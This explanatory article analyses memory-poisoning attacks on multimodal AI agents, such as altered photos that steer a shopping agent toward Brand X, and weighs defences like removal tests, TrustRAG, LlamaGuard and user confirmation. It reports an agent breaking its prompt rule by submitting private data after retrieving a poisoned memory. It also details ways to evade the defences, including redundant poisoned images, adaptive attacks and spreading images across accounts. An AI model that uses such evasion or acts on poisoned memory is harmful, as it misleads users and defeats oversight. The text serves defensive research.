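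### Two images with the same aim

The removal test also fails when two memories have the same effect. In this example, which uses invented scores, the attacker has altered two of the shopper's photos, A and B, and either one is enough to make the agent choose Brand X.

| Memories available | Plan | Divergence from the original plan |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Brand X desk | – |
| B only | Brand X desk | 0.05 |
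| A only | Brand X desk | 0.05 |
| Neither | Compare desks by price | 0.75 |

Removing either A or B alone has almost no effect because the other photo is still there, so only removing both would reveal the attack. Both scores are far below 0.7, and the defence flags neither photo.

An attacker can get the same protection from a photo ranked outside the top five. The formula removes $m$ from the whole bank, so if the agent searches again, the sixth-ranked item moves into the top five. If that item is another poisoned photo, the plan stays the same.

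Qian removed two poisoned images together when measuring the attack, but the live defence removes one memory at a time. The paper leaves removing several memories at once to future work because of the number of combinations. Testing every pair among five memories would take ten more runs, which is slow but possible. Twenty memories form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups.

Two tests that need less computation would also catch this example. The system could run the agent with one memory at a time, and A and B would each produce the Brand X plan on their own. It could also remove all the memories from one source at a time, which takes one run per source. An attacker could evade the source test by spreading photos over several accounts. A genuine memory can also change the plan on its own, so both tests would still need a way to judge whether the influence was legitimate.

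### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. For illustration, suppose that one memory in 10,000 is poisoned, that the defence catches 90% of poisoned memories and that it flags 3.2% of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.032} \approx 0.003$$

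or about 0.3%. A scan of 10,000 memories would produce roughly 320 false alarms and would probably find the one poisoned photo. Raising the divergence threshold to 0.9 would cut the false alarms to 90, but with a detection rate of 62%, still only about 0.7% of alarms would be correct.

This differs sharply from the test conditions, where perhaps one case in seven was poisoned. At that rate, more than 80% of alarms would be correct. An F1 of 0.86 is therefore a poor guide to how the defence would perform on a bank with very little poison.

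The calculation treats 3.2% as the share of harmless memories flagged, but the paper doesn't make clear what the rate counts. It could also be the share of ordinary requests with at least one flag. If the rate applies to each of five retrieved memories independently, about 15% of ordinary requests would lose at least one genuine memory. A shop with 100,000 requests a day would then have roughly 15,000 affected requests, compared with 3,200 if the rate applies to requests.

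The attacker designs the living-room photo to appear whenever somebody asks about office furniture. For those requests, one of the five retrieved memories might be poisoned, and about 88% of alarms would then be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. For requests about anything else, nearly all alarms would be false. An operator could therefore look for photos that the test flags repeatedly on one topic, although the test would also flag genuine memories about budgets and allergies this way.

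A false alarm may do little harm if the agent only leaves the memory out of one answer, but if the agent deletes the memory, the shopper loses it for good. In Qian's case study, the agent answers without the flagged photo's influence, but the paper doesn't specify whether the photo stays in the memory bank.

### An attacker who knows the test

Qian also tested attacks designed to get past CognitiveGuard:

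| Attack | ASR-M |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Visual Inception | 8.3% |
| Prepared for purification | 14.7% |
| Keeps the two plans similar | 12.3% |
| Keeps the memory relevant | 11.8% |
| All three methods | 18.4% |
| All three, allowing for majority votes | 24.7% |

With the defence, the last attack still succeeded through the poisoned photo in about one request in four. That is three times the rate for the ordinary attack, but far below the 82.3% without a defence. Qian assumes that this attacker knows the whole system and notes that the attack requires many more resources, but gives no figure.

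A determined attacker might succeed more often. An image attack normally calculates how each pixel affects the result. That is difficult here because the divergence score depends on two plans that a language model writes partly at random, and the paper doesn't explain how this was done. If the attack used a rough approximation, a more precise method could raise the success rate, as happened with purifiers. The listed attacks also don't include planting a second image, which would exploit a weakness in the removal test without better optimisation.

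#### A measure that shares the defence's weakness

Most of these results use ASR-M, and Qian's checks for it include a removal test much like the one in the defence. In the example of photos A and B, the agent recommends Brand X every time, and removing either photo alone doesn't change that. If the test removes only one memory at a time, none of those recommendations would count as caused by the photos, so ASR-M could be close to zero even though the attack succeeded on every request.

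GHR avoids this problem because it counts hits regardless of their cause. Its fall from 85.1% to 9.7% is therefore the best evidence that CognitiveGuard stops the ordinary attack in the simulated shop, even though GHR relies on text similarity.

Qian reports only ASR-M for the adaptive attacks, where the shared weakness matters most. An attack that keeps the two plans similar is designed to evade the same kind of comparison that decides whether a hit counts. Its ASR-M of 12.3% could be an underestimate, and so could the 24.7%. Reporting GHR for these attacks, along with a run using unpoisoned photos, would show whether they are.

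### Comparing memories with each other

A poisoned memory may also stand out because it leads to different advice from the others. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that compares the conclusions an agent draws from related memories and looks for one that differs. If the agent would recommend a plain wooden desk based on each of four photos of the shopper's home, but Brand X based on a fifth, the fifth photo is worth checking.

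This could catch photos A and B if the other three memories agreed with each other, because Brand X would be in the minority. It would fail if copies of the poisoned photo filled all five places. If most of the set were poisoned, a single genuine photo would look like the exception. The allergy problem also remains, since a user may have mentioned her allergy once and shared 20 pictures of cheese.

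Qian cites *A-MemGuard* as the basis for the source-tracking defence, but the version tested did not compare the conclusions that different memories supported. The results for Visual Inception therefore do not measure how well such a comparison works.

Qian tested TrustRAG, a defence adapted from text systems. It drops retrieved images whose CLIP similarity is below 0.6, then has GPT-4 check whether the recommendation is consistent with what remains. This reduced ASR-M to 48.7% and added 0.4 seconds to each request. The similarity threshold looks badly suited to typed requests, because genuine photos usually score far below 0.6 against a written description. If the filter compared images with the text of the request, it would drop most genuine photos and might keep a strongly optimised adversarial image.

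Bouzidi and colleagues set the limit much lower, at 0.10, in the retrieval filter that did little against Lucid. They call this filter an anomaly score and describe the attack's success rate as unchanged, but it was unchanged on only two of the four memory systems. It fell on NGMemory and UniversalRAG, by three questions in total if each system had 16. Little of the drop on NGMemory was due to the filter, since the search still returned the planted entry every time. Ordinary answers on NGMemory also got worse, with F1 (here, overlap with the correct answer) falling from 0.545 to 0.453.

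An upper limit on similarity might make more sense. Optimised photos can match a request better than any genuine photo, so an unusually high similarity could be a warning sign. The attacker could respond by stopping the optimisation as soon as the image reached the top five, but this would leave a smaller margin for keeping it there.

### Rules and safety classifiers

Developers often put a general safety filter around an agent, whatever its memory contains. Zhang and colleagues tested two such filters against MemVenom, their attack on web agents: a set of fixed safety rules and LlamaGuard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table shows how often the agent retrieved the poison and the attack achieved its goal. The paper doesn't name the agent's model, but the figures without a defence match those for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct when the goal was to open a decoy page.

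| Safeguard | SeeAct | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.97% | 80.15% |
| Fixed rules | 77.65% | 75.97% |
| LlamaGuard | 75.89% | 50.71% |

LlamaGuard noticeably improved the ReAct agent's protection, but the attack still succeeded about half the time. The fixed rules made little difference for that agent. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often either safeguard blocked ordinary tasks.

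Instructions in the agent's prompt were not enough either. The SeeAct prompt printed in the paper tells the agent not to log in or make final submissions, and to stop when a task requires potentially harmful actions. In the private-data test, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct submitted the data in 97.73% of cases after retrieving the poisoned memory. The data was a made-up code and the page was a mock-up, so the model may have treated the action as harmless, but it still broke the rule against final submissions.

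A safety classifier looks for dangerous content, but opening a web page is not obviously dangerous, and recommending a desk is even less so. In Qian's shop, filtering the input left ASR-M at 71.5%, and moderating the output left it at 78.9%. The filters had almost nothing to detect because neither the request nor the recommendation contained anything improper.

Checking whether an action serves the user's request would work better against MemVenom. A person who asks for a Cadillac dealer has no reason to want a bank transfer, so a system could block the transfer without knowing why the agent proposed it. But the same check would approve the Brand X desk, since the shopper asked for a desk.

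### Asking the user

The operator can also make the agent ask the user before it pays, deletes a file or sends personal data. A user who sees a request to transfer money to a stranger while looking for a car dealer will probably refuse. Confirmation would protect her even if a poisoned memory got past every other check, as long as the agent's software enforced it so that the model couldn't skip it.

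It would help the shopper less. A message asking whether to buy a Brand X desk for $180 describes a real product at a real price, and she can't tell that the agent would otherwise have suggested a different one. She could judge better if the message gave the reason for the choice, such as "chosen to match your living-room photo", and showed the memory behind it. A button to repeat the search without that photo would let her run a removal test herself. This would need only one extra run, and only when she wanted it.

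Showing the user the stored picture is particularly useful against hidden perturbations, because people still see the original content. If the assistant told the allergic user that her dish was a bowl of fruit and displayed the photo beside the answer, she would see pasta with Parmesan. Neither the removal test nor the relevance judge compares the assistant's description with what a person sees. Showing the picture wouldn't help if it had been visibly edited and showed something she had never seen, and people who confirm dozens of purchases may stop looking.
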